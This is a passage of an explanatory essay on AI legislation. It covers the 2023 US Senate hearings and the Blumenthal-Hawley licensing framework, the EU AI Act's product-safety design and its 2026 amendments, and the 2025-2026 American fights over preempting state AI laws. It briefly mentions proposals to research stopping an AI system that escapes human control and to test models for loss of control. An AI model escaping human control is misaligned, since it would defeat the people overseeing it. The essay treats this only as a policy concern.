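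Coons replied that those agencies lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii made the stronger objection that the same system can write a joke or help with election fraud, so its maker can't say in advance which use to regulate. Rules on use work much better for a system that a bank buys to assess loans than for a chatbot that answers anything. By the end of the hearing, Montgomery had told Booker that she could "absolutely" imagine the need for a specialised agency.

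Both positions fit the companies' commercial interests. IBM sold AI to businesses and had no consumer chatbot, while a licence for only the most powerful models would have fallen on OpenAI and a few rivals. Altman volunteered for that burden and wanted to spare small companies and researchers. But he also told Hirono that the licence wasn't meant for the capabilities models had in 2023, so it would have burdened OpenAI little at first.

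Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Sam Altman to define what the law would cover. Altman said the easiest test was the amount of computing used to build a model, but he preferred a test of abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. A test of abilities matches the danger better, since a computing test may miss a small, dangerous model, but officials would need reliable ways to measure those abilities.

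### Doubts about an agency

In the second half of the hearing, the subcommittee's two leaders questioned the licence their colleagues had been promoting. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor and state attorney general, said that even if Congress created ten new agencies, the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientists. He said there were five failures for every regulatory success, and that this was true of the FDA, the IAEA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Marcus, Altman and Welch had just offered as models. Marcus himself had warned that heavy rules might shut out small companies and achieve nothing.

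Hawley thought industries usually ended up controlling the agencies that regulated them. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by AI to sue, including in class actions. Altman thought people could sue already. Marcus answered that litigation could take a decade and would make lawyers rich, and that the law had no good way to handle billions of small falsehoods. Hawley asked whether he thought courts would be slower than Congress.

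The dispute shows how much the choice of analogy matters when the analogy leads to an institution. Officials license reactors to prevent accidents, whereas a lawsuit requires someone who has already been hurt and can prove it. Hawley relied on the threat of a large verdict to make companies careful in advance. That threat works fairly well when a company can afford to pay the verdict, but poorly when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for.

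Hawley also asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Marcus, who had signed it, explained that the pause would have left all other research alone, and said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". Altman preferred tests that a model must pass to "a calendar-clock pause". Blumenthal said the rest of the world wouldn't wait, and Booker said nobody was pausing. Nobody at the hearing mentioned that biologists had paused the riskiest gene-splicing experiments in 1974 without any law requiring it. The closest anyone came was Blumenthal's praise for international cooperation on the human genome.

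### The framework of September 2023

By the next hearing, on 25 July 2023, Blumenthal had decided that the country needed "some kind of regulatory agency" and should pay for research into stopping an AI system that escaped human control. He and Hawley had just introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation*, 2024). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, compared future models to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill if badly designed, and recommended testing and audits.

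Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September. The one-page text that Blumenthal's office published combined an agency to license developers, which Blumenthal had come to favour by July, with the private lawsuits that Hawley had called for in May. It also asked Congress to make clear that Section 230 doesn't cover AI. The agency's staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules "to mitigate capture", which answered Hawley's complaint about agencies.

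The licence would have applied to companies that developed advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. A company would have had to register information about its models, manage risks, test before release, look after its data and report serious incidents. The page didn't explain whether the body would approve each model or only the company behind it. Federal officials faced the same choice over gene splicing in 1977, and proposed licensing laboratories instead of approving each experiment. Models change often, as experiments did, which is a reason to license the developer. However, officials may hesitate to withdraw a licence because doing so would shut down the whole company.

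The AI framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released in September 2023 did not mention nuclear power, and the duties it proposed would suit a medical device company at least as well as a reactor operator. It also called for "safety brakes", which sounds like a way to stop a machine but meant telling people when AI was making a decision and giving them a right to human review.

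The subcommittee discussed the framework on 12 September. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), shows Brad Smith of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, supporting the licence and the independent agency. He also wanted an actual safety brake, which he compared to the circuit breaker in every building, wherever AI controlled the electricity grid or the water supply. William Dally of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, said existing laws covered many uses and that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". He added that no country or company controlled a chokepoint, a position that suited Nvidia because it was the company closest to being one.

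Blumenthal also answered colleagues who thought existing laws were enough. He said the country already had safety rules for airlines and drugs, and nobody took that to mean it could do without rules for medical devices or cars.

### Why no licence became law

The framework never became a detailed bill. Blumenthal hoped to have one ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). A year after the framework's release, its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies, still listed it as proposed (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). Since the Senate never voted on it, no roll call shows who would have opposed a licence. The other evidence points to opposition from Senate leaders and committees.

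Hawley had predicted trouble in July, when he complained of "absolutely zero movement" on bringing technology bills to the floor and blamed the leaders of both parties. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, was running a separate effort with three other senators. Their plan, published in May 2024, recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and didn't include a licence. National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* reported that the group had left most of the drafting to the committees.

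The licence proposal was at a disadvantage because it had started in the Judiciary Committee. That committee could write rules about lawsuits, but a new technology regulator would also have concerned the Commerce Committee, whose senior Republican, Ted Cruz, opposed heavy regulation of AI. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass, by unanimous consent, a simpler bill stating that the old immunity in Section 230 didn't cover chatbots. Cruz blocked it by objecting. A new agency had little chance if the Senate wouldn't pass even this short bill.

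President Joe Biden acted without Congress. His executive order of October 2023 required companies to report safety tests on models that used more than a set amount of computing, a threshold of the kind Altman had described to Ossoff, but did not require them to get permission. Republicans won the White House and the Senate in November 2024, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Nothing about reactors had changed, but the politics had, and perhaps so had OpenAI's view of the burden a licence would place on it.

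Blumenthal and Hawley carried parts of the framework into later bills. In July 2025 they proposed letting people sue AI companies over the use of their data and creative work, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025). Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that in September they proposed that the Energy Department test advanced systems before release. The tests would look for the risk of weaponisation and loss of control, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. Blumenthal still used the lesson of social media to promote a bill on children and chatbots, which the Judiciary Committee approved unanimously, according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children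 from AI Chatbots Approved*.

### Who testified

One explanation for the weak result is that the industry had taught senators how to think about AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined the subcommittee's six AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, coded passages of one to six lines, and wrote memos on recurring assumptions. The three that stood out were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies are defending American values by building it. Leach calls the last one "AI nationalism".

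In Leach's account, industry witnesses supplied these ideas and senators adopted them, often without the qualifications. Altman said that OpenAI's systems couldn't yet help cure cancer or address climate change, but Blumenthal later listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach thinks such talk makes present harms seem justified by the promised benefits and makes firm limits seem futile or un-American.

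The paper's claim that the industry dominated the hearings depends on how one counts. The text says that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants", but the methods section gives 21 witnesses and the appendix also lists 21. A recount of the appendix gives these totals:

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses out of 21 |
|---|---|
| People listed only as technology industry | 8 |
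| Also people with a current industry tie and another role, such as Marcus | 11 |
| Also former industry staff | 13 |

Even 13 of 21 is not an overwhelming majority, and it includes some of the industry's best-known critics, such as William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and came to warn about it. Three of the eight ran small companies working on deepfakes, whose interests differed from Microsoft's. Leach has a better case in the three hearings on general rules, where company executives made up five of the nine witnesses. No witness in the series represented a trade union, though Blumenthal had called job losses his "biggest nightmare".

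The order of events is also a problem for Leach's account of influence. One of the main examples of a senator repeating the industry's promises is Durbin's praise for AI's "enormous" potential, which came in his opening statement on 16 May, before Altman testified. Durbin may well have got the idea from companies in private or from the news, but the transcript can't show that.

The belief that AI was inevitable didn't always lead to the conclusions Leach expects. Booker and Dally both said that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle. Dally then argued that controls would fail without international cooperation, while Booker asked what kind of agency Congress should create. Leach also quotes Altman's wish to protect small companies as an example of support for unfettered development, but leaves out Altman's remark moments later that some systems should be "licensed in a very intense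 way". The paper doesn't discuss the licensing proposals.

Leach shows convincingly that senators and executives shared assumptions, and that few people at the hearings challenged them. The paper gives examples and not frequencies, so it can't show how common the assumptions were. Its method also can't show whether they changed any senator's position. Leach acknowledges that lobbying and research funding matter too, but a study of public hearings can't measure either.

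### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Scholars have compared AI with nuclear technology far more carefully than senators did in seven-minute rounds of questions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They fall into four areas: the early years of a powerful technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

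Critics have a substantial case against the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is easy to copy and hard to detect, private companies lead AI development, and the technology changes faster than treaties do. Governments also disagree about the danger of AI, whereas Hiroshima had shown what an atom bomb could do. Many works on an "IAEA for AI" stress these limits, and some add that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules.

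Hatz accepts the differences but argues that the comparison is useful in three ways even if the two technologies aren't closely alike. It provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry between states. It provides warnings, as when the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, partly because the plan seemed to lock in American dominance. And it makes bold proposals respectable, because serious people once made similar ones. Altman used the IAEA this way when he told Durbin that his idea sounded naive but had a precedent.

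The argument is persuasive for scholars, though it proves a little less than it seems to. Almost any earlier technology differs from AI in ways that can serve as warnings, so the argument doesn't show that nuclear history is a better guide than aviation or medicine. Hatz also reviewed only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, whose writers presumably thought it worth studying. Legislators have a further difficulty, because knowing that inspections designed for uranium won't work on software is useful but doesn't tell them what to put in a bill.

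Several of the works propose controlling chips as governments control uranium, which a legislature could enact. Chips are physical and few companies make the best ones, but they give off no radiation for an inspector to detect, and the controls would not cover a stolen copy of a finished model. The 2023 framework also called for limits on exports of AI hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. But the government had started restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, seven months before Graham asked Altman about nuclear plants.

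## The European Union's AI Act as product-safety law

While American senators compared AI to reactors, ladders and medicines, the European Union was already negotiating a law based mostly on one comparison, to products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed in April 2021 to regulate AI much as the EU regulates those products. The AI Act became law in 2024 with that structure largely intact, but legislators had added a separate chapter for models like the one behind ChatGPT, which fitted the comparison badly.

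### How a lift gets its CE mark

Since 1985 most EU product laws have left out the technical detail and listed "essential requirements", the results a maker must achieve. For example, a lift mustn't move while a landing door is open, and a toy for children under three mustn't have parts small enough to choke on. European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC, then write technical standards that explain how to achieve those results. Once the EU's Official Journal lists one of these as a "harmonised standard", authorities must presume that a product following it meets the requirements the standard covers. A maker can use another method but has to prove that it works.

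Before a maker can sell a product, someone must check it against the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. Makers of most toys do this themselves. For a lift or a pacemaker, a "notified body", a testing organisation approved by a national government, examines the design, the factory or the finished product. The maker then signs a declaration, puts the letters CE on the product and can sell it in every member state. National authorities inspect goods already on sale and can order recalls.

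The CE mark is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements, sometimes backed by an outside check. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone for years, although a German notified body had certified its quality system.

### The April 2021 proposal

The European Commission could have started from other comparisons. In 2017 the European Parliament had asked it to consider treating the most advanced robots as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. In October 2020 Parliament drafted its own regulation on ethical principles for AI. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) acknowledged that draft, but the Commission put its concerns into a product law.

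The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, left most AI alone, and required "high-risk" systems to meet essential requirements and carry a CE mark. Some systems were high-risk because they served as safety components in products that already needed outside checks. Modrall (2021), in *EU Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, described how this part relied on existing laws for machinery, toys and lifts. Others were high-risk because their purpose appeared on a list, now called Annex III, which included marking exams, sorting job applications and scoring borrowers. This was ordinary product law when applied to software that controls a lift's brakes, but an analogy when applied to software that marks exams.

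The analogy suited the EU's legal powers. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it, and they give it no general power to protect fundamental rights. But Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonise national laws to keep the single market working. The first recital in the European Commission's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* (2021) describes the law as a way to improve that market and ensure free movement for AI-based goods and services. National governments would lose the power to add their own restrictions, much as American states did when Congress passed a single labelling standard for modified food.

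The comparison with products explains the Commission's choice of essential requirements and conformity checks better than the EU's treaty powers do. The treaty required a law about the market, but the EU also used Article 114 for the Digital Services Act of 2022, which makes online platforms assess the risks they create and involves no CE marks.

Parliament provisionally gave the Act to its internal market committee, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Artificial intelligence act*. The civil liberties committee later won an equal share of responsibility for it, which probably helped the rights provisions that Parliament added in 2023.

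### A program that ranks job applicants

Under the European Commission's *Employment* guidance, a program that reads CVs, scores the applicants and shows a recruiter the best five is high-risk. This holds even though the recruiter can overrule the program, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. A program that only files CVs in a searchable database or schedules interviews is exempt.

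The Act calls the software company the "provider" and requires it to look for risks, such as lower scores for women, and reduce them. The provider must use relevant and representative training data, keep technical documentation, make the program record what it does, and write instructions for employers. A person must be able to oversee the program and overrule it, and the program must be suitably accurate and secure.

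Under *Article 43* (European Commission), the company checks all this itself, with no notified body. Following *Annex VI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), it confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, checks its technical documentation against the essential requirements, and confirms that it developed the program as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration, adds a digital CE mark and registers the program in an EU database. The company must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, unless it planned and documented the change beforehand. After the sale, it must monitor the program and report serious incidents.

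The employer, or "deployer", must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge and keep the program's records. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it must also warn workers and their representatives before using the program at work, and tell people that AI is involved in decisions about them.

| | Lift | Program that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| One essential requirement | It can't move while a landing door is open | A person can overrule its rankings |
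| Harmonised standards | Detailed ones for doors, brakes and cables | One by October 2026, on quality management |
| Check before sale | Notified body | The company itself |
| Person most at risk | The passenger | The applicant, who neither buys nor uses it |

### Rights, remedies and standards

Product-safety law assumes a finished product whose maker is known and has chosen its purpose. Management Solutions (2021), a consultancy, noted that the proposal classified AI by its intended purpose, in line with existing product-safety law. The CV program mostly meets these conditions, but whether it treats people fairly depends partly on the employer. A program trained on applicants to a German bank may rank applicants to a Portuguese hotel badly, and its maker may never find out.

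Critics objected that breaches of rights are hard to define in a technical specification. Engineers can agree on how much weight a cable must hold, but a program that screens CVs could predict job performance equally well for men and women and still shortlist fewer women, and courts and legislators would have to decide whether that is discrimination. The Institute for Law & AI review also warns that calling AI a product may draw attention away from risks during development and from harms to rights that don't look like harms to consumers.

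People affected by AI also had little say under the 2021 proposal, because product law deals mainly with makers and authorities. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the proposal that year for giving individuals no way to complain to a regulator. More than 100 civil society organisations asked in November 2021 for rights of redress and for compulsory assessments of AI's effect on fundamental rights.

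Standards were the third weak point. Companies can afford to send experts to standards committees for years at a time, while trade unions and consumer groups usually take part without a vote. A committee made up largely of software engineers would therefore help decide what "representative" data means for job applicants. The public often has to pay to read the finished standards. The European Court of Justice established only in 2024, in a case about toy standards, that the Commission couldn't refuse to release harmonised standards merely to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests.

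The Commission had a reasonable answer to much of this. Its *AI Act* page argues that people often can't find out why an AI system reached a decision, so an applicant may have no way to tell whether it was unfair. Laws against discrimination and on data protection still apply, and the records that the Act requires could make them easier to enforce. The Commission defended self-checks in 2021 by saying that auditors were only beginning to learn how to examine AI, and the Act lets it require outside checks later. But the provider gives its documents to authorities, not to the applicant, who must first suspect unfair treatment and then persuade an authority or a judge to look.

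### ChatGPT and the intended purpose

A model like the one behind ChatGPT can rank CVs, write poems or explain a medical scan, and its maker doesn't choose which. Before ChatGPT existed, Belgium pointed out in comments to the Council of the EU (2021) that people can repurpose AI systems. In November 2021 a compromise text from the Council added an article on "general purpose AI systems". It left them outside the law unless someone sold them for a regulated purpose, and that person then became the provider. The law could still treat AI as a product because the maker's duties moved to whoever gave the system its purpose.

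The Council changed its position on general-purpose AI systems in 2022. The text it adopted on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's release, applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might use in high-risk ways, and left the details for the Commission to work out later. The Council still treated the model as a product with a label, so a provider could avoid the requirements by ruling out every high-risk use in its instructions.

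Parliament moved further from product law on 14 June 2023, when it adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Developers of "foundation models" would have to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, rights, democracy and the environment, regardless of how the models were used. Developers of models that generated text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Parliament wanted nearly everyone who used a high-risk system on the Annex III list to assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it.

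In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave models to codes of conduct. This was a coherent defence of the product-safety approach, since a model with no purpose isn't yet a product. It also suited Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which were building models and lobbying their governments. National industrial interests probably explain the timing better than that argument does, because all three governments had accepted the Council's rules for general-purpose systems a year earlier.

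That December the negotiators agreed on two levels of duty. All makers of general-purpose models must document them, give companies that build on them the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Free and open models get some exemptions. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

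Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) used about a thirtieth of that, and outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 used about twice the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the figure was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then making. Like the EU's rules for genetically modified organisms, the threshold depends on how the product was made, but it creates only a presumption. A maker can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can add models below the threshold if they are capable enough.

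The number is a rough measure, because better methods can produce a stronger model from less computing. Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls it an "initial threshold" and says officials should adjust it. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025, but the threshold was still 10^25 in the Act's text of July 2026.

Parliament's rights assessment survived in a narrower form. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, it applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A town council that ranks job applicants with AI must describe who might be harmed, how people will supervise the program and what the council will do if things go wrong, and send the results to the authorities, but a supermarket chain using the same program does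 not have to. Parliament also won individuals the right to complain to the authorities, and the right to an explanation when a listed high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them.

### An addition to the frame

The new chapter added to product-safety law without replacing it. The CV program must still meet the essential requirements, go through its maker's self-check and carry a CE mark. If a software company builds the program on another company's model, the software company is still the provider, and the model's maker only has to supply documents. An employer who uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants may also become a provider, because the Act places the maker's duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. This settles who legally counts as the maker, but an employer who has never seen the training data can hardly check the system.

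The rules for the largest models look more like the Digital Services Act, which also uses the term "systemic risk", sets a size threshold and gives the Commission direct supervision of the biggest companies. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and AI models by their capabilities.

According to the same briefing, the Commission hasn't yet asked for any standards on general-purpose models. Companies can instead follow a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code doesn't give a company the main convenience of product law, a legal presumption that it has complied.

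### Liability

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives to help people sue. The AI liability directive would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of the harm the directive would cover. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so that October. Industry had opposed the directive, and by then the Commission was concentrating on European competitiveness.

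The other proposal became law as the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. Some American bills of 2025 would do the same. The directive applies to products put on sale after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective AI system needn't prove that the maker was careless, and a court may presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence. But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. If a CV program wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant has suffered none of these harms and must rely on discrimination or data protection law, without the help that the withdrawn directive would have offered. The EU's liability rules therefore treat AI as a product, but leave out most of the harms on the Annex III list.

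### The digital omnibus

Harmonised standards were supposed to make the Act workable, but their late arrival delayed it. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, and according to the European Parliamentary Research Service the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard arrived only in October 2026. Many governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules.

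On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). It wanted the high-risk rules to start only after it had confirmed that standards and other tools were ready. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

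The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. A CV program already on sale by its deadline can still be sold to private employers without meeting the requirements until its design changes significantly. The regulation applies this exemption to "individual units" of the same type and model, a term that fits manufactured products such as lifts better than software.

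The amendments also shifted some regulation back to older product laws. Machinery makers will follow AI requirements written into the machinery regulation instead of most of the Act. The definition of a "safety component" now depends more on the provider's intent, and under the regulation, software meant only for convenience or better performance has no safety function.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Defenders of fundamental rights make the opposite complaint, that job applicants must wait 16 more months for protections legislators agreed on in 2023. Both are right that the omnibus left the essential requirements for a CV program almost unchanged.

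The omnibus went beyond intended purpose in one provision, a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this, and also general image generators whose makers could reasonably foresee such output and lack adequate safeguards against it. Product law has long required makers to consider foreseeable misuse, but here such misuse can keep a general-purpose system off the market. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

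## AI in American legislatures, 2025 to 2026

By early 2025 few people in Congress still proposed licensing AI developers, and the main dispute was whether states could regulate AI at all. Republicans had taken control of the Senate, and Ted Cruz of Texas, who had blocked Josh Hawley's bill on chatbots in 2023, now chaired the Commerce Committee. Cruz compared AI to the internet of the 1990s and talked about a race with China. Other legislators compared it to a defective product or, less openly, to a dangerous facility or a bank.

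### The internet as a success story

On 8 May 2025, Cruz said that America should repeat what it had done "at the dawn of the internet" (Senate Commerce Committee, transcript of *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). In his account, Congress deregulated in 1996, President Clinton's government regulated lightly, and a ten-year ban on internet taxes from 1998 stopped the states from breaking up online commerce, while Europe chose heavy regulation. He said the two economies had been about the same size in 1993 and America's was now more than 50 per cent larger.

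Cruz's history was selective. The 1996 Act also made it a crime to send indecent material to children online, and its most lasting contribution was Section 230, the immunity that senators on the Judiciary Committee had called a mistake in 2023. The growth figures are weak evidence too, because Cruz himself credited the shale oil and gas boom with part of the gap, and America's population grew faster than Europe's.

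Some of his colleagues drew other lessons from the same period. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked Sam Altman of OpenAI whether the internet age had done a good job of protecting children. "I would say not particularly," Altman said. Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, asked whether President Trump's cost-cutters would have cancelled the publicly funded project that created the internet. She used the comparison to support funding for national laboratories.

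Altman wanted "an approach like the internet", but later repeated his 2023 argument that AI differs from social media, so he accepted the comparison for the internet's growth but not for its best-known problem. He also told Brian Schatz of Hawaii that people want to be able to expect AI to be safe without testing it themselves, as they do with aeroplanes. Passengers can expect that partly because the government approves aircraft designs before passengers fly in them, but minutes earlier Altman had said that prior approval for AI would be disastrous.

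### What a race requires

Tim Sheehy of Montana recalled that Germans and Austrians had led early nuclear research, and that the Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space. He said America won both races, the nuclear one through a massive government effort with universities. He concluded that AI companies needed the government to support them but also to stay out of their way. His examples support only the first part, because the government funded and directed both the atom bomb project and the Moon landings.

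Speakers at the hearing used the race analogy to justify nearly every proposal. Witnesses cited it when asking for power plants, faster permits, more electricians, skilled immigrants and simpler export rules. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted technical standards and an alliance of democracies that she called a "tech NATO". Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wanted to protect research budgets. The analogy was a reason to act quickly but didn't imply any particular policy, so members used it to argue for what they already supported.

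State laws came up because of the cost of complying with many different rules. Altman told Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming that he couldn't easily imagine following 50 sets of them, and none of the other witnesses disagreed. Cruz's example was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest models, which he likened to a motor vehicle office that registers AI. California's legislature passed the bill by wide margins and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but Cruz said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated".

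### Ten years without state laws

Cruz ended the hearing by asking whether the witnesses would support a "10-year learning period" for state AI laws, or some other form of federal preemption. Altman wasn't sure what a learning period was, but he liked the idea of a single, light federal approach. Brad Smith of Microsoft told Cruz, "your analogy, your example, was this worked for the internet", and added that the federal government should lead on product safety and prerelease reviews.

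Three days later the House Energy and Commerce Committee published a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. It contained no federal reviews of the kind Smith had mentioned. *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, from the free-market R Street Institute, traces the idea to Adam Thierer, a senior fellow there. He suggested it in a 2024 paper that drew on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. Thierer also cited the Act in testimony to the House, and CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, made the same argument.

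This is one of the clearest cases of a comparison shaping a remedy. Thierer had a precedent for a temporary federal bar on state action with no federal rules to replace it, and the House bill had the same structure. But the 1998 Act covered far less, as the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) makes clear in describing what the House bill would have stopped states from enforcing:

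| | Internet Tax Freedom Act (1998) | House AI moratorium (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What states couldn't do | Impose new taxes on internet access, or taxes that singled out online sales | Enforce laws aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decisions |
| What they could still do | Regulate privacy, fraud and safety online | Enforce general laws that treated AI like other technology, and laws that made AI easier to adopt |
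| First term | Three years | Ten years |
| Result | Congress extended it and made it permanent in 2016 | The Senate removed it |

Cruz's figure of ten years was therefore wrong for the original Act, as The Washington Times (2024) had already shown in an article that favoured preemption. The difference between taxes and safety rules matters more. States lose revenue when Congress forbids a tax, but no other government has to collect it instead, whereas people lose the protection of a forbidden safety rule unless Congress provides it. The 1998 Act also left states free to pass other internet laws. In 2002 California required companies to tell people when hackers had taken their personal data, and every other state eventually followed. A true copy of the 1998 Act would have banned special taxes on AI but allowed a state law on deepfakes.

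Cruz's other proposal, a "regulatory sandbox" that he said would be modelled on the early internet, had even less to do with the 1990s. The SANDBOX Act, which he introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers of federal rules. Clinton had no such scheme, and regulatory sandboxes are usually modelled on a programme that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2016 to let firms try new products under supervision.

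### Why the Senate removed the moratorium

The House passed the tax bill on 22 May 2025 by one vote. In the Senate, it could pass with a simple majority only if its provisions affected the budget, which a plain moratorium on state AI laws doesn't do. Senators therefore tied the moratorium to federal money. Under their version, the Associated Press (2025) reported, only states that held back on AI rules could get subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. This funding condition, which had no counterpart in the 1998 Act, made the moratorium less popular.

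The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) described a rare alliance of Democrats and hardline Republicans against the plan. According to Axios (2025), Republican opponents valued their own states' AI laws and worried about losing the internet grants. Governors of both parties objected too.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had compared AI to Napster in 2023, wanted to protect her state's 2024 law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise. According to Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025), it cut the proposed moratorium on state AI laws from ten years to five and supposedly exempted laws that protected children, artists and workers. The consumer group said this fixed nothing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium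 Amendment* collected similar complaints, including one that the vague wording would let technology companies challenge almost any state law in court.

Blackburn abandoned the deal in less than a day. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate, in a speech reported by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She said that Congress had never passed an online privacy law and that the states had acted instead. Cruz used the internet to argue that Congress should keep the states out, but Blackburn thought it showed that Congress wouldn't act in their place.

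Early on 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 for Marsha Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Maria Cantwell, a co-sponsor of the amendment, said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that Congress couldn't "run over good state consumer protection laws". The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz voted for removal after his compromise with Blackburn collapsed. State interests and the threat to broadband money explain the result better than any change of mind about the internet analogy, since Cruz and his allies kept comparing AI to the internet.

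### Preemption by executive order

House Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill late in 2025 but gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that he justified by the race with foreign rivals. It told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. It also asked for a draft federal law to override state rules. Having learned from the summer's defeat, the administration wanted the draft to spare state laws on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI.

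A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The task force still has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, which is difficult when Congress has passed no general law on AI.

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for the federal law it wanted, and Blackburn released a rival draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* called Blackburn's draft the foremost opponent of the president's own AI policy. The dispute between Republicans was now about what a national rule should contain, much like the dispute over gene splicing in 1978. New York and Illinois were still due to start enforcing new laws on the largest AI developers on 1 January 2027.

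### Chatbots as defective products

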